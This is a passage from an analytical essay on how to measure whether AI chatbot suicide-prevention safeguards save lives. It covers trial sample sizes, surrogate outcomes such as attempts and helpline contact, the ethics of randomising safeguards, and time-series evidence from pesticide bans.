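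Neither programme reduced self-harm. Over 18 months, 3.1% of the usual-care group harmed themselves, compared with 3.3% of those offered care management and 3.9% of those offered skills training, according to the NIH Pragmatic Trials Collaboratory's *SPOT Finds No Reduction in Suicide Risk for At-Risk Adults* (2022). The rate of self-harm was 29% higher with skills training than with usual care (confidence interval 2% to 64%). The increase was not significant for severe self-harm alone or for a broader definition of self-harm, so there is some evidence that skills training did harm, but it is not overwhelming. The trial recorded 45 suicide deaths across the three groups.

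This is the most relevant of the four trials to chatbots, because the programmes were cheap, reached people mainly through online messages, and supplemented their existing care. The skills training was based on a therapy that works in person, but offering it seems to have done more harm than good. Psychiatric News (2022) reports that Simon and colleagues took this as an argument only against these low-intensity programmes, not against looking for suicidal patients and helping them.

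The last column of this table applies the sample-size formula to the death rate in each trial's comparison group or, for Simon's, in the whole trial. The lithium figure is very rough because it depends on two deaths.

| Trial | People analysed | Suicides | People per group needed to detect a 20% reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motto and Bostrom | 389 letters, 454 no letters | 15 and 21 in five years | 7,600 |
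| Fleischmann and colleagues | 872 contact, 827 usual care | 2 and 18 in 18 months | 16,000 |
| Katz and colleagues | 255 lithium, 264 placebo | 1 and 2 in about a year | 47,000 |
| Simon's trial | About 6,200 in each of three groups | 45 in total in 18 months | 146,000 |

Pooling small trials helps, but it doesn't provide enough participants to show whether a safeguard prevents deaths. *Effectiveness of brief interventions and contacts after suicide attempt* (Homan, Marciniak and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 36 trials with 9,552 participants and found lower odds of another attempt after brief help. Deaths weren't among the review's main outcomes. At the death rate in Fleischmann's usual-care group, a single trial would need more than three times as many participants as all 36 combined.

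### Why small trials exaggerate

A small trial usually misses a modest effect. When it does find one, it tends to make the effect look too big.

Suppose a treatment that prevents 20% of suicides is tested on two groups of 1,000 people. On average, 20 people die in the untreated group and 16 in the treated group. With about 36 deaths in total, the groups have to differ by about 12 deaths for the result to be significant, for example 24 against 12. So any trial of this size that finds a significant benefit will show the treatment preventing about half of suicides or more, at least two and a half times the true effect. About one in ten trials of this size would find a significant benefit. If journals, newspapers and clinicians pay attention only to that one, people will think the treatment works much better than it does.

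Luck of this kind probably inflated Fleischmann's result, but is unlikely to explain all of it. The counts of 2 and 18 give a 95% confidence interval of about 56% to 99% for the reduction in suicides. The interval allows for chance, but not for misreported causes of death. I would be surprised if a larger trial with good death records found a reduction near 90%.

Researchers can also exaggerate an effect by choosing which results to emphasise. In Motto and Bostrom's trial, letters looked more effective at two years than at five, so a reader who sees only the two-year result will overestimate how well the letters work.

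Reviews can make the problem worse. In *Effects of lithium on suicide and suicidal behaviour*, Nabi, Stansfeld and colleagues (2022) point out that earlier reviews of lithium used a statistical method that leaves out trials in which nobody died by suicide. Since most small trials have no suicides, this discards most of the evidence and may have inflated the apparent benefit. When they included those trials, they found two suicides among 1,278 people given lithium and five among 1,300 who weren't. These numbers are compatible with anything from a 97% reduction in the odds of suicide to more than a doubling.

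### What chatbot trials have measured

The chatbot trials closest to this question measured symptoms. ReachMD reports on one that randomly assigned 995 distressed university students to a conversational AI platform, group therapy or a waiting list. The trial followed the students for about six months and found lower anxiety at 12 weeks with the AI than with group therapy. At the US suicide rate, we would expect one death in every 14 trials of that size and length.

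Refractor describes a trial of Therabot, a mental health chatbot, with 106 participants. CrisisTalk explains that Therabot has built-in safeguards for conversations about suicide. The trial's comparison group had no chatbot for the first four weeks, so the trial tests the whole product and can't show what the safeguards contribute.

An Ohio State pilot came nearer to testing a crisis feature. According to ReachMD's *Chat-based Crisis Response Planning Shows Promise for Preventing Teen Suicide* (2026), brief, structured chat sessions guided suicidal adolescents through writing down ways to cope and people to contact. Pilots like this mainly test whether people will use a programme. In June 2026, Kelly, Franz and colleagues reviewed how chatbots respond to suicide risk in *Generative AI Chatbot Responses to Suicide and Self-Harm*, and still called for research on how those responses affect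 clinical outcomes.

### Could a big platform do better?

ChatGPT has over a billion weekly users, so a trial with two groups of 2.5 million would include about 0.5% of them. No hospital could run a trial that large, but hospitals often know when their patients die. OpenAI usually sees only that an account has become inactive. The user may have died, switched to another chatbot or stopped needing one. A developer can't count the deaths in a trial unless it links its users to death records.

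If the developer learned of only half the deaths in each group, the trial would need twice as many users. The result could also be wrong if the developer learned of a larger share of the deaths in one group than in the other. A safeguard such as Trusted Contact gives the developer another person who might report a death. The developer could then hear about more deaths in the group with the safeguard, which would make the safeguard look dangerous.

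The developer should randomise users rather than individual conversations. If conversations were randomised, someone could see a helpline banner on Monday but not on Thursday, and their death on Friday couldn't be counted in either group. Each user should also stay in the same group across phones and computers. For alerts to parents, it makes sense to randomise whole families, since a parent who gets an alert about one child may start watching that child's siblings too.

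Dilution is a harder problem, because most users never trigger a safeguard and it can't help those who don't. If a safeguard prevents 20% of suicides among users who trigger it, but they account for only 15% of all suicides among users, the overall reduction is 3%. The developer then needs about 123 million people per group instead of 2.5 million.

It can avoid most of this by running the risk detector on everyone and assigning users to groups when the detector first flags them. If flagged users die by suicide at the same rate as the patients in Simon's trial, about 0.16% a year, detecting a 20% reduction requires about 220,000 people per group. OpenAI estimated in 2025 that 1.2 million users a week show signs of suicidal planning or intent, so it could enrol enough people in less than a week and then follow them for a year.

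But a 20% reduction is a lot to expect from a banner. In the invented example from the first section, a banner saved only about one in 60 of the people who saw it and would otherwise have died.

| Who takes part (illustrative) | Reduction in suicides | People per group for one year |
|---|---|---|
| All users, if the safeguard could help anyone | 20% | 2.5 million |
| All users, if 15% of suicides are among those who trigger it | 3% | 123 million |
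| Flagged users | 20% | 220,000 |
| Flagged users, if the safeguard saves one in 60 | 1.7% | 35 million |

A trial of flagged users could therefore detect the effect of a very good safeguard fairly easily. It would need tens of millions of flagged users to detect the effect of a weak one, which might still be worth having if it cost almost nothing.

Contamination also weakens a trial. Many people use several chatbots, so someone assigned to see no banner on ChatGPT might see one on Claude. If 30% of the comparison group got equivalent help elsewhere, a 20% reduction in deaths would look like 15%, and the trial would need about twice as many users. The developer has to keep counting users who leave. If an alert to a parent drives a teenager to another chatbot and the teenager later dies, that death still counts in the group with alerts.

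For the same reason, the trial has to compare everyone assigned to the safeguard with everyone assigned to go without it, whether or not they used it. Only 39% of the patients offered skills training in Simon's trial took it up. The NIH Pragmatic Trials Collaboratory reports that self-harm was most common among patients who started a programme and quit within three months, and least common among those who declined at the outset. This doesn't show that refusing help protects people or that quitting endangers them, because the patients chose for themselves and may have differed from the start. A programme that few people want won't prevent many deaths, and in the trial's protocol, *Population-based outreach versus care as usual to prevent suicide attempt*, Simon, Beck and colleagues (2016) argue that low participation is part of the result.

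### Comparing two safeguards

A developer unwilling to leave anyone without a safeguard could compare two versions of it, such as a banner alone and a banner with a chatbot that helps the user decide whom to call.

The US Department of Veterans Affairs has run a large trial like this. *Caring Letters Sent by a Clinician or Peer to At-Risk Veterans* (Reger, Legler and colleagues, 2024) reports the results for 102,709 veterans who had contacted a crisis line. All were to receive nine caring cards over a year, with half randomly assigned to cards signed by a clinician and half to cards signed by a fellow veteran. In the following year, 7.6% of the clinician group and 7.4% of the fellow-veteran group attempted suicide, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

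So it makes little difference who signs the cards, but they might work equally well or not at all, whoever signs them. Reger and colleagues tried to find out whether the cards are worth sending by comparing recipients with veterans who hadn't been sent any, mostly from before the programme began. The rate of attempts was almost the same in both groups, although recipients used more mental health care. This is much weaker evidence than a randomised comparison, because the groups weren't assigned at random and part of the study period spanned the start of the pandemic.

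Two active safeguards are also likely to differ less from each other than either does from no safeguard. If one prevents 20% of suicides and the other 25%, a trial needs about 14 times as many people to show that the second is better than the first as to show that the first is better than no safeguard.

### Consent and stopping rules

Researchers normally ask people for consent before assigning them to a group in a trial. Simon and colleagues assigned everyone first, then asked for consent only from those offered a programme. They did this because patients who agree in advance to receive outreach aren't typical of the patients a health system would contact. The researchers never contacted the usual-care group.

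US rules allow researchers to waive consent only if a study adds no more than minimal risk. Some reviewers doubted that any study of suicidal patients could qualify. The team persuaded them to separate the risk the patients already faced from any risk the study added. Patients in usual care would get the same treatment as they would have without the trial.

The Department of Veterans Affairs classed its study of caring cards as an evaluation instead of research, so the study needed neither individual consent nor approval from an ethics board. I think a chatbot company would be wrong to avoid these requirements by calling its own trial a product test. Patients in Simon's trial belonged to health systems that had told them about research on their records and left out anyone who had asked not to be contacted. A developer could offer its users the same choice and ask an outside ethics board to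 approve the trial. This would be better than showing a consent form to each user who has just mentioned suicide.

The developer also needs to decide in advance when to stop the trial. Repeated checks of the results make a false positive more likely, and with five checks at the 5% level, the chance of at least one is about 14%. Stopping at the first good result also exaggerates the benefit, for the same reason that small trials do. Researchers who plan several checks therefore usually require much stronger evidence at the early ones.

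Simon and colleagues planned to check for harm three times a year, but never for benefit. They expected to finish enrolling patients before they had full results for half of them, and stopping early would only have returned patients to usual care. An AI developer, however, could give a successful safeguard to everyone the same day, so it should probably check for both harm and benefit, with a committee outside the company reviewing the results.

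Investigating deaths one by one wouldn't replace these checks, because it would mislead for the same reasons that case reviews do. In a trial with 2.5 million users per group, about 350 people in the comparison group would die by suicide in a year even if nothing went wrong with the trial. The developer would have to be ready to explain that to families and reporters.

### Is it wrong to withhold a safeguard?

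In a trial of flagged users, software would identify everyone in the comparison group as possibly suicidal, and the developer would deliberately withhold the new safeguard from them. Many people will find that indefensible, even if the trial produces useful evidence. The patients in Simon's usual-care group at least had a doctor or therapist, whereas a chatbot user might not have told anyone else about their suicidal thoughts.

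Simon's team argued that the comparison group gets what it would have got anyway. That defence is also weaker here, because a chatbot developer decides what its product normally includes, while researchers studying a health system usually take its normal care as given. The developer can't justify leaving out a safeguard by saying that the product already lacked it.

Safeguards can also do harm, and we can't tell from good intentions which ones will. Skills training looked safe until Simon's team compared it with usual care. *Mechanisms of brief contact interventions in clinical populations* describes a British trial of letters and phone calls in which people who got them returned to hospital for self-harm more often than people who didn't. They may have become more willing to seek help, which would be a good result, but nobody could have predicted the higher rate of return. The withdrawal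 that Judd and colleagues observed in a chatbot could also do harm, by discouraging users from looking for help.

Launching a safeguard for everyone still carries the risk that it does harm, and leaves no comparison group. If 1,400 ChatGPT users a week die by suicide, as in the earlier illustration, a safeguard that raised that number by 5% would cause 70 more deaths a week, and the developer would have no way to notice.

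I find this reply convincing for some safeguards and not for others. Nobody should randomly give users instructions for suicide to find out whether refusing saves lives. Removing helpline banners from people who already get them would also be hard to justify, because the banners barely inconvenience users and a trial would probably be too small to detect their benefit. New alerts to friends and parents are better candidates for a trial. They could save a life or expose a teenager to an abusive parent, and reasonable people disagree about which happens more often. A trial could keep every existing safeguard in both groups and add alerts to only one.

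The developer could instead run a trial without denying anyone access, by leaving Trusted Contact open to everyone and randomly choosing who gets a prompt to set it up. But if the prompts raised use from 1% to 5% of users, and the feature prevented a fifth of suicides among the people using it, the suicide rate would be only 0.8% lower in the prompted group than in the other group. At the US suicide rate, detecting that difference would take about 1.7 billion people per group, more than use ChatGPT.

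Developers may not have long to run the more demanding kind of trial. Once parents, regulators and courts expect every chatbot to send alerts, a company that withholds them from anyone will look negligent, much as withholding lithium seemed wrong to the veterans' doctors. The easiest time to randomise is before launch, when the developer can still honestly say it doesn't know whether the alerts will help.

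## When can a more common outcome stand in for deaths?

A trial can be much smaller if it counts something more common than deaths. An event measured in place of the one that matters is called a surrogate outcome. *Hospital Presenting Self-Harm and Risk of Fatal and Non-Fatal Repetition* (Carroll, Metcalfe and Gunnell, 2014) pooled studies of people who had gone to hospital after harming themselves. Within a year, 16.3% harmed themselves again and survived, while 1.6% died by suicide. A trial among such patients would need about 22,000 people per group to detect a 20% reduction in suicides, but only about 2,000 to detect a 20% reduction in repeat self-harm.

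The possible surrogates for deaths in evaluating a chatbot safeguard can be ordered by how close they are to deaths. The furthest is a reply that follows the developer's guidelines, which is what compliance scores measure. Next come a click on a helpline, contact with a person, less suicidal thinking and fewer attempts. A developer can measure the more distant outcomes sooner and more cheaply, but there are more steps at which an improvement in them could fail to reduce deaths.

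Suicide researchers also use outcomes that are far removed from death. *Comparison of two suicide screening instruments for identifying high-risk individuals in prison* compared two questionnaires with staff decisions, such as ordering night-time checks or a psychiatric consultation, because the researchers expected no deaths in their sample. Those decisions mostly reflect how worried the staff were. Similarly, the number of alerts a chatbot sends mostly reflects how its detector works.

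### The heart drugs that raised deaths

People who have frequent extra heartbeats after a heart attack are more likely than other patients to die suddenly. Certain drugs suppress the extra beats, so it seemed reasonable that they would also prevent deaths, and the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial tested whether they did.

According to the trial's *Preliminary report* (1989), the researchers first tried the drugs on 2,309 patients, then randomised only the 1,727 whose extra beats a drug had suppressed. Judged by the surrogate, the treatment had therefore already worked in everyone they randomised. Over an average of ten months, 56 of the 730 patients taking encainide or flecainide died (7.7%), compared with 22 of the 725 taking a placebo (3.0%). That is about one extra death for every 21 patients treated. The researchers stopped giving both drugs.

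Journal Watch reports a final count of 63 deaths among 755 patients on the drugs and 26 among 743 on placebo. The groups had similar numbers of non-fatal problems such as fainting and heart failure, so counting those wouldn't have revealed the danger either.

The extra beats were a warning sign, but suppressing them did not remove the underlying risk, and the drugs made fatal heart rhythms more common. If a trial had measured only extra beats, the drugs would have looked successful.

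### Prentice's criteria

The statistician Ross Prentice proposed a strict definition in the same year. Prentice (1989), in *Surrogate Endpoints in Clinical Trials*, required that a test of whether a treatment affects the surrogate also be a valid test of whether it affects the true outcome. For deaths, this comes down to two main conditions:

death rate, given the surrogate ≠ death rate overall

death rate, given the surrogate and the treatment = death rate, given the surrogate

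The first condition means that the surrogate has to predict death. The second means that once we know a patient's result on the surrogate, learning which treatment they got shouldn't change our estimate of their risk of death. This requires the treatment to affect deaths only through the surrogate. Extra heartbeats met only the first condition. If the drugs had affected deaths only by suppressing extra beats, fewer patients would have died on the drugs than on placebo.

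Whether a surrogate is valid depends on which interventions are being compared. Prentice gives the example of smoking, which might be a good surrogate for lung cancer in a trial of two education programmes, but not in a trial of drugs meant to prevent cancer, since a drug could work without anyone smoking less. Similarly, helpline calls might be a reasonable surrogate for comparing two designs of a helpline banner, but they would be a poor one for comparing a banner with an alert to a parent, because the parent can help without the teenager calling anyone.

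### Comparing effects across many trials

Prentice's second condition is hard to check in a single trial, so statisticians now usually compare results across many trials. *Surrogacy Beyond Prognosis* (Buyse, Saad and colleagues, 2022) separates two questions that people often confuse. The first is whether patients who do better on the surrogate live longer, and the second is whether treatments that improve the surrogate more also improve survival more.

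We can answer the second question with a graph that has one dot for each trial. Each dot's horizontal position shows the treatment's effect on the surrogate, and its vertical position shows the effect on the true outcome. The closer the dots are to a straight line, the better we can predict one effect from the other. Statisticians measure this with R², the share of the variation in effects on the true outcome that the effects on the surrogate account for.

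Breast cancer research shows that an outcome can predict how individual patients fare without predicting how well a drug works. Among patients who took cancer drugs before surgery, those with no cancer left in the removed tissue later relapsed or died at less than half the rate of the others. But across 12 trials with 11,955 patients, how much a drug raised the share of patients with cancer-free tissue was almost useless for predicting its effect on relapse and death (R² = 0.03). The time until the cancer returned or the patient died was a much better surrogate, with an R² of 0.85 for overall survival in trials of drugs for one type of early breast cancer.

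Buyse and colleagues explain how a surrogate can predict a patient's outcome well but a treatment's effect badly. Patients with milder disease tend to do well on both outcomes, which creates a correlation even if neither affects the other. Treatments can also have effects that bypass the surrogate, as the heart drugs did. And doctors often respond to the surrogate. For example, if a clinic phones every patient who reports suicidal thoughts, a treatment that reduces these reports will also reduce the calls.

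Poor surrogates are common even in cancer research, where statisticians have studied surrogates most. *Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial reports (CONSORT-Surrogate)* (Manyara, Davies and colleagues, 2024) cites a review of surrogates used in cancer trials. Treatment effects on the surrogate correlated only weakly with effects on survival for 52% of them, and strongly for just 23%.

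### A safeguard that looks like a success

A chatbot safeguard could fail in much the same way as the heart drugs. The numbers in this example are invented. A million of a chatbot's users are suicidal in a given year, and 3,000 of them would die if the chatbot did nothing. Half of the million tell the chatbot how they feel. It persuades some of them to confide in a friend, which prevents a tenth of the deaths in this half. It also shows a helpline to 60% of this half, which saves one in 60 of those who see it and would otherwise have died.

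The developer then releases a new version that shows the helpline to 95% of users who tell it they are suicidal. It also warns users that it may alert somebody, and a fifth of the people who would have told the chatbot they were suicidal now do not.

| | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| Suicidal users who tell the chatbot | 500,000 | 400,000 |
| Users who see a helpline | 300,000 | 380,000 |
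| Deaths prevented by talking | 150 | 120 |
| Deaths prevented by the helpline | 15 | 19 |
| Deaths that still happen | 2,835 | 2,861 |

Twenty-six more people die, even though helpline displays rise by 27% and the share of correct responses rises from 60% to 95%. Conversations about suicide also fall by a fifth, which the developer could mistake for a fall in suicidal thinking.

The new version shows a helpline to more people but causes more deaths, and comparing individual users wouldn't reveal this. In both versions, users who see a helpline are less likely to die (about 0.27%) than suicidal users who don't (0.29% in the old version and 0.30% in the new one).

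We don't know how many users would stop disclosing suicidal thoughts. Coppersmith, Bentley and colleagues (2024) warn in *Automated Real-Time Tool for Promoting Crisis Resource Use for Suicide Risk (ResourceBot)* that people in research studies may under-report suicidal thoughts if they know the researchers will intervene, but the one test they cite had mixed results. Saltz and Leibowicz report that many people hide suicidal thoughts to avoid being forced into hospital.

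### Do helpline prompts lead to contact?

Social media platforms showed helplines automatically long before chatbots did, but *Improving Uptake of Mental Health Crisis Resources* (Cohen, Dobias and colleagues, 2023) noted that little research had examined whether young people use the helplines.

*Randomized Controlled Trial of an Online Machine Learning-Driven Risk Assessment and Intervention* (Jaroszewski, Morris and Nock, 2019) tested a way to make users of Koko, an online peer-support service, more likely to use crisis services. The trial included 1,580 users whose posts Koko had classified as signs of a crisis. Everyone saw a list of crisis services. Koko also asked a randomly chosen half how likely they were to use one, and only 21.8% of them answered "very likely". Those who gave a different answer could pick a reason for their reluctance and read a short reply. For example, users who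 feared that a helpline would send the police learned that this happens in less than 1% of cases.

Several hours later, Koko asked both groups whether they had tried any of the services. People given the extra step were 23% more likely to say yes. This is good evidence that the way a chatbot offers a helpline matters, but it doesn't show what the list itself achieves, because both groups saw it.

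The result also depends on what users said they did, and only 41% answered the follow-up. Among those who had earlier told Koko that they weren't in crisis, 40.7% said they had used a crisis service. Jaroszewski and colleagues suspect that some of them had been in crisis. People may also have counted opening a web page as trying a service. Koko's users were anonymous, so the researchers couldn't check their answers against the helplines' phone records.

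Coppersmith and colleagues adapted the same approach for 74 adults with recent suicidal thoughts, who answered several short surveys a day on their phones for two weeks. Whenever someone reported suicidal intent above 1 on a scale from 0 to 10, the app offered crisis services and tried to address any reluctance. This happened 221 times, across 36 people. They responded 87% of the time, but nobody reported using a crisis service afterwards. The most common reasons were that a crisis service wouldn't help, that they wanted to handle things themselves, and that it would take too much time or effort.

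With only 36 people, the true rate of use could be as high as about 8% by the rule of three. The cut-off was also low, so some of these people may not have needed a helpline at that moment. Even so, a developer who measured only engagement with the app would have reported 87% and missed that nobody called.

A more personal referral may work better than a link. Saltz and Leibowicz cite research finding that, for adolescents with depression and anxiety, a "warm handoff", where one provider directly connects the patient to the next, was more effective than an electronic referral. A chatbot that stays in the conversation while the user calls might come closer to a warm handoff than a banner does.

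Referrals could also have unwanted effects. *Impact of online mental health screening tools on help seeking* found that people who used online questionnaires that referred them to in-person care were more likely to search later for ways to end their lives. People who chose those questionnaires may have been more unwell to begin with, so this doesn't show that the referrals did harm, but it is a reason to keep following users after they see a referral.

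### Does contact prevent suicidal behaviour?

The trials below tested contact that a health service or researcher started, such as phone calls, letters and visits. Someone who calls a helpline during a crisis may respond differently.

*Acute‐Phase Interventions After Self‐Harm for Preventing Suicide and Recurrence* (Roncete, Farhat and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 60 trials that began treatment within a month of self-harm. Brief contact had no statistically significant effect on repeat self-harm, but it was associated with fewer deaths after more than a year.

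| Outcome after more than a year | Odds ratio with brief contact | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat self-harm | 0.77 | 0.53 to 1.12 |
| Suicide deaths | 0.34 | 0.15 to 0.79 |

An odds ratio of 0.34 means the odds of death were 66% lower with contact. Anyone using repeat self-harm as the surrogate would have concluded that contact might well do nothing, and could have abandoned a treatment that saves lives. Problem-solving therapy, which teaches people to find practical solutions to their difficulties, had a similar pattern of results at six to twelve months.

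Contact could have the same size of effect on deaths as on self-harm, because both confidence intervals include a 40% reduction in the odds. The results therefore don't establish that contact prevents deaths without preventing self-harm. The estimate for deaths also includes Fleischmann's trial, in which the causes of death were uncertain, and it changes from a 66% reduction to a 50% reduction when the analysis includes trials in which nobody died. Roncete and colleagues calculate that in a new setting, the true effect on deaths could be anything from a 93% reduction in the odds to a 62% increase.

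Some of the difference may come from how researchers count self-harm. Carroll and colleagues found a one-year repetition rate of 13.7% in studies that counted hospital admissions and 21.9% in studies that asked patients. That gap is bigger than the effect of most treatments. Relying on hospital records can also make a helpful safeguard look harmful. Suppose a safeguard reduces self-harm from 20 people in 100 to 18, but also makes people more willing to seek care, so the share who go to hospital afterwards rises from 60% to 75%. Hospital records would then show an increase from 12 people to 13.5.

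The type of self-harm matters too. Roncete and colleagues counted all self-harm, whether or not the person meant to die, and found signs of larger effects in trials that enrolled only people with suicidal intent. Homan's review, described in the previous section, did find fewer repeat suicide attempts after brief help. Attempts may therefore be a better surrogate than self-harm in general.

But more contact doesn't always help. In *Peer Support Intervention for Suicide Prevention Among High-Risk Adults in Michigan*, 24 of 161 people who were offered peer support attempted suicide within six months, compared with 28 of 163 who got enhanced usual care. The difference could easily be due to chance, and the trial was too small to rule out a modest benefit. It found no significant effect on suicidal thoughts either.

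### Are suicidal thoughts a good surrogate?

Researchers often measure suicidal thoughts because a questionnaire is cheap and nearly every participant in a high-risk trial has a score that can improve. In *Effectiveness and gender-tailoring of suicide prevention interventions for men*, nine of the studies reviewed measured suicidal thoughts, three measured attempts or similar behaviour, and only one measured deaths, but nobody died in that study.

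Scores on suicide questionnaires are only loosely related to whether people later attempt suicide. *Development and validation of the Durham Risk Score* (Kimbrel, Beckham and colleagues, 2021) cites a study of four widely used questionnaires, none of which had an AUC above 0.67 for predicting attempts. Reducing suicidal thoughts may still prevent attempts, but only trials that measure both can show whether it does.

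*Clinical Trial Evidence on Suicide Risk Assessment and Prevention Strategies* found no consistent definition among registered trials of how large an improvement has to be to matter. A further problem with chatbots is that users may report fewer suicidal thoughts because they have become less willing to talk about them. An anonymous survey outside the chatbot would reduce that problem, though people who are doing badly may be less likely to answer it.

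### How closely do attempts track deaths?

Suicide attempts are a much closer proxy for suicide deaths. In Carroll's review, 3.9% of people who went to hospital after self-harm died by suicide within five years. But the ratio of non-fatal self-harm to suicide deaths varies widely between groups.

| Group | Harmed themselves again within a year | Died by suicide within a year | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
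| Men | 16.9% | 2.7% | 6 to 1 |
| Women | 16.4% | 1.2% | 14 to 1 |
| Studies of older patients | 17.9% | 2.4% | 7 to 1 |
| Studies of younger patients | 16.5% | 1.1% | 15 to 1 |
| Studies in Europe | 17.1% | 1.6% | 11 to 1 |
| Studies in Asia | 10.0% | 1.7% | 6 to 1 |

Men and women were about equally likely to harm themselves again, but men were more than twice as likely to die. The estimates for Asia show the same problem, though they come from only a few studies. Repeat self-harm was much less common there than in Europe, but deaths were not.

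A safeguard could therefore reduce self-harm while increasing deaths. Suppose it prevents 100 repeat episodes among women but causes 60 among men, and the ratio of deaths to episodes stays the same for each sex. Episodes would fall by 40, but deaths would rise by about three, with about seven fewer among women and ten more among men. A developer that uses attempts as a surrogate should at least report the results separately by sex and age.

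The ratio of attempts to deaths is even higher among the young. *Risk of subsequent self-harm, suicide attempts and suicide* followed young people after their first hospital treatment for self-harm. Within a year, 8.33% attempted suicide and 0.26% died by suicide, or one death for every 32 people who attempted it. A trial of alerts to parents could detect an effect on attempts with far fewer teenagers than it would need to detect an effect on deaths, but this would fall far short of showing that the alerts affect deaths.

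Many people also die without an earlier attempt that a hospital could have recorded. In Northern Ireland, *Mortality risk following self‐harm in young people* found that only 22.6% of 155 young people who died by suicide had gone to an emergency department for self-harm during the nearly four years studied. Carroll and colleagues report that about half of people of all ages who die by suicide have harmed themselves before, whether or not they went to hospital. A safeguard could prevent every repeat attempt and still miss most of the people who die on their first attempt. Prentice's second condition rules out this kind of bypass.

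### What a developer could use now

On this evidence, none of the more common outcomes can replace deaths the way time to relapse or death can replace overall survival in some breast cancer trials. Suicide attempts are the best available surrogate. They are serious injuries in their own right, so a safeguard that prevents them is worth having even if nobody can show that it prevents deaths. Hospital records and confidential surveys together would measure attempts better than either would alone.

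Confirmed contact with a person is the next best stand-in for deaths, mainly because it can reveal safeguards that don't work. If a banner is supposed to save lives by getting people to call a helpline, and no more people call after it appears, then it isn't saving lives that way. If more people do call, we still have to find out whether the calls help. People can accept an offer of help and end up no better off, as with the online skills training that seemed to increase self-harm.

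Helpline displays, helpline clicks and compliance scores are useful for finding faults in the software. A developer should fix a chatbot that fails to recognise a suicidal user, whatever effect the fix has on deaths. But nobody should convert a 50% improvement in a compliance score into a number of lives saved.

### How to validate a surrogate for chatbots

To properly validate attempts or helpline calls as surrogates for deaths, researchers would need many trials that measured both. A leukaemia study suggests how one large company could manage this. *Validation of Minimal Residual Disease as Surrogate Endpoint for Event-Free Survival* explains that the method needs at least ten trials, but the researchers had only two. So they divided them by region into 28 smaller units, with a median of 170 patients each, and compared the treatment's effects across the units.

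A chatbot developer could do the same with a trial in many regions, but the units would have to be far larger. If flagged users died by suicide at the rate in Simon's trial, we would expect about one death every four years among 170 of them. To have an 80% chance of detecting a 20% reduction in deaths, a single unit would need about 440,000 flagged users for a year, and 28 such units would need about 12 million. At OpenAI's estimate of 1.2 million users a week, enrolling that many would take more than ten weeks because many users would show signs in more than one week.

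The safeguards would also have to vary. If every region tested the same banner with the same small effect, the points on the graph would be too close together to fit a useful line. The developer could instead test several ways of getting users to talk to a person, such as a plain banner, Koko's extra step, and a chatbot that stays while the user calls. It should analyse alerts to parents separately, because alerts can work without the user contacting anyone.

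The results could then give future trials a target called the surrogate threshold effect, which is the smallest effect on the surrogate that would let us confidently predict a benefit for the true outcome. For example, the line might imply that a safeguard has to reduce attempts by at least 15% before we can be confident that it reduces deaths at all. If a later trial found a 10% reduction, we would have evidence that the safeguard reduces attempts, but we still couldn't be confident that it reduces deaths.

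Even a successful validation could go out of date. In advanced bowel cancer, the time until the disease worsened predicted survival with an R² of 0.98 in early trials, but only 0.46 in a later analysis, after doctors had gained more treatments for patients whose disease had worsened. Chatbots change faster than cancer treatment, so a developer that validated helpline calls as a stand-in for deaths on one model would have to keep counting deaths on the next, in case users respond differently.

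## What can staged releases and linked death records show?

Developers usually launch a safeguard without randomising who gets it. To learn what it did, researchers then have to compare people who got it with similar people who didn't. The crudest comparison is between the national suicide rates before and after the launch.

Suppose that 10% of Americans who die by suicide had used a chatbot, and that a new safeguard prevents 5% of those deaths. National suicide deaths would fall by 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.5%, or about 245 of 49,000 a year. Chance alone makes the annual count vary by roughly its square root, so the difference between two years with identical underlying risk has a standard deviation of √(49,000 + 49,000), or about 313. Two such years would differ by more than 245 deaths about 43% of the time. Real changes in risk add further variation. KFF's provisional US total for 2025 was nearly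 250 higher than the total for 2024, and a rise of that size would almost exactly cancel the safeguard's benefit.

The 10% figure is invented and may be too low, since the broadcaster Michigan Public reports that over half of surveyed US adults say they have used chatbots. If half of the people who die had used one, the same safeguard would prevent about 1,225 deaths a year, or 2.5%. Chance would rarely produce a fall that big, but a change in the economy or in how coroners classify deaths could.

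### When a national rate does show an effect

Researchers can do better than comparing two years. An interrupted time series fits a trend to the months before a change, extends it, and compares it with what happened next:

deaths in month t = a + b × t + c × (0 before the change, 1 after) + d × (months since the change)

The old trend is a + b × t, c is a sudden jump, and d is a change in slope. The method assumes the old trend would have continued if nobody had changed anything.

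The best-known successes come from restricting access to a means of suicide. Sri Lanka phased out three highly hazardous pesticides between 2008 and 2011. According to *Suicide prevention through means restriction*, the country's suicide rate fell 21%, from 18.3 per 100,000 people in 2011 to 14.3 in 2015. The rate of pesticide suicides halved, from 8.5 to 4.2, while the rate by other methods barely rose, from 9.9 to 10.1. In 2015 there were an estimated 937 fewer pesticide suicides than expected from the earlier trend (95% confidence interval 574 to 1,389).

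The effect was visible because pesticides accounted for nearly half of all suicides and the bans covered the whole country. South Korea's ban, which began in late 2011, is harder to interpret. In *Long-term effectiveness of banning highly hazardous pesticides on suicide mortality*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) found that pesticide suicides fell from an average of 244 a month before the ban to 81 afterwards. These deaths were already falling before the ban, so Kim and colleagues credit it with a 48% reduction instead of the full 67%, with a confidence interval from a 5% increase to a 72% reduction. The result also depends on when they assume the ban began to work. Moving that date back by a year shrank the estimated change in slope by about two-thirds and made it statistically insignificant.

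South Korea's total suicides averaged 1,120 a month before the ban and 1,121 after it, so someone who had only the totals would conclude that the ban did nothing. Kim and colleagues argue that people didn't simply switch methods, because the rise in the most likely alternative began in 2008, three years before the ban. If they are right, the ban had a real benefit that the totals hid because suicides by another method were rising for unrelated reasons.

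Results from other countries mostly favour pesticide bans. *Preventing suicide by restricting access to Highly Hazardous Pesticides (HHPs)* reviewed nine studies from six Asian countries, all of which found fewer pesticide suicides after the bans. Only five measured suicides by all methods, and four of those found a fall. Only one of the nine studies had a low risk of bias throughout.

Death certificates record the method, so researchers studying pesticide bans can look only at the deaths a ban could have prevented, but certificates don't record whether the person talked to ChatGPT. A developer that knew which of its users had died could run an interrupted time series on them alone, looking for a break in the month it added a banner. But if it also released a new model that month, or if many teenagers joined at the start of the school year, it couldn't tell which change caused the break.

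### The antidepressant warning

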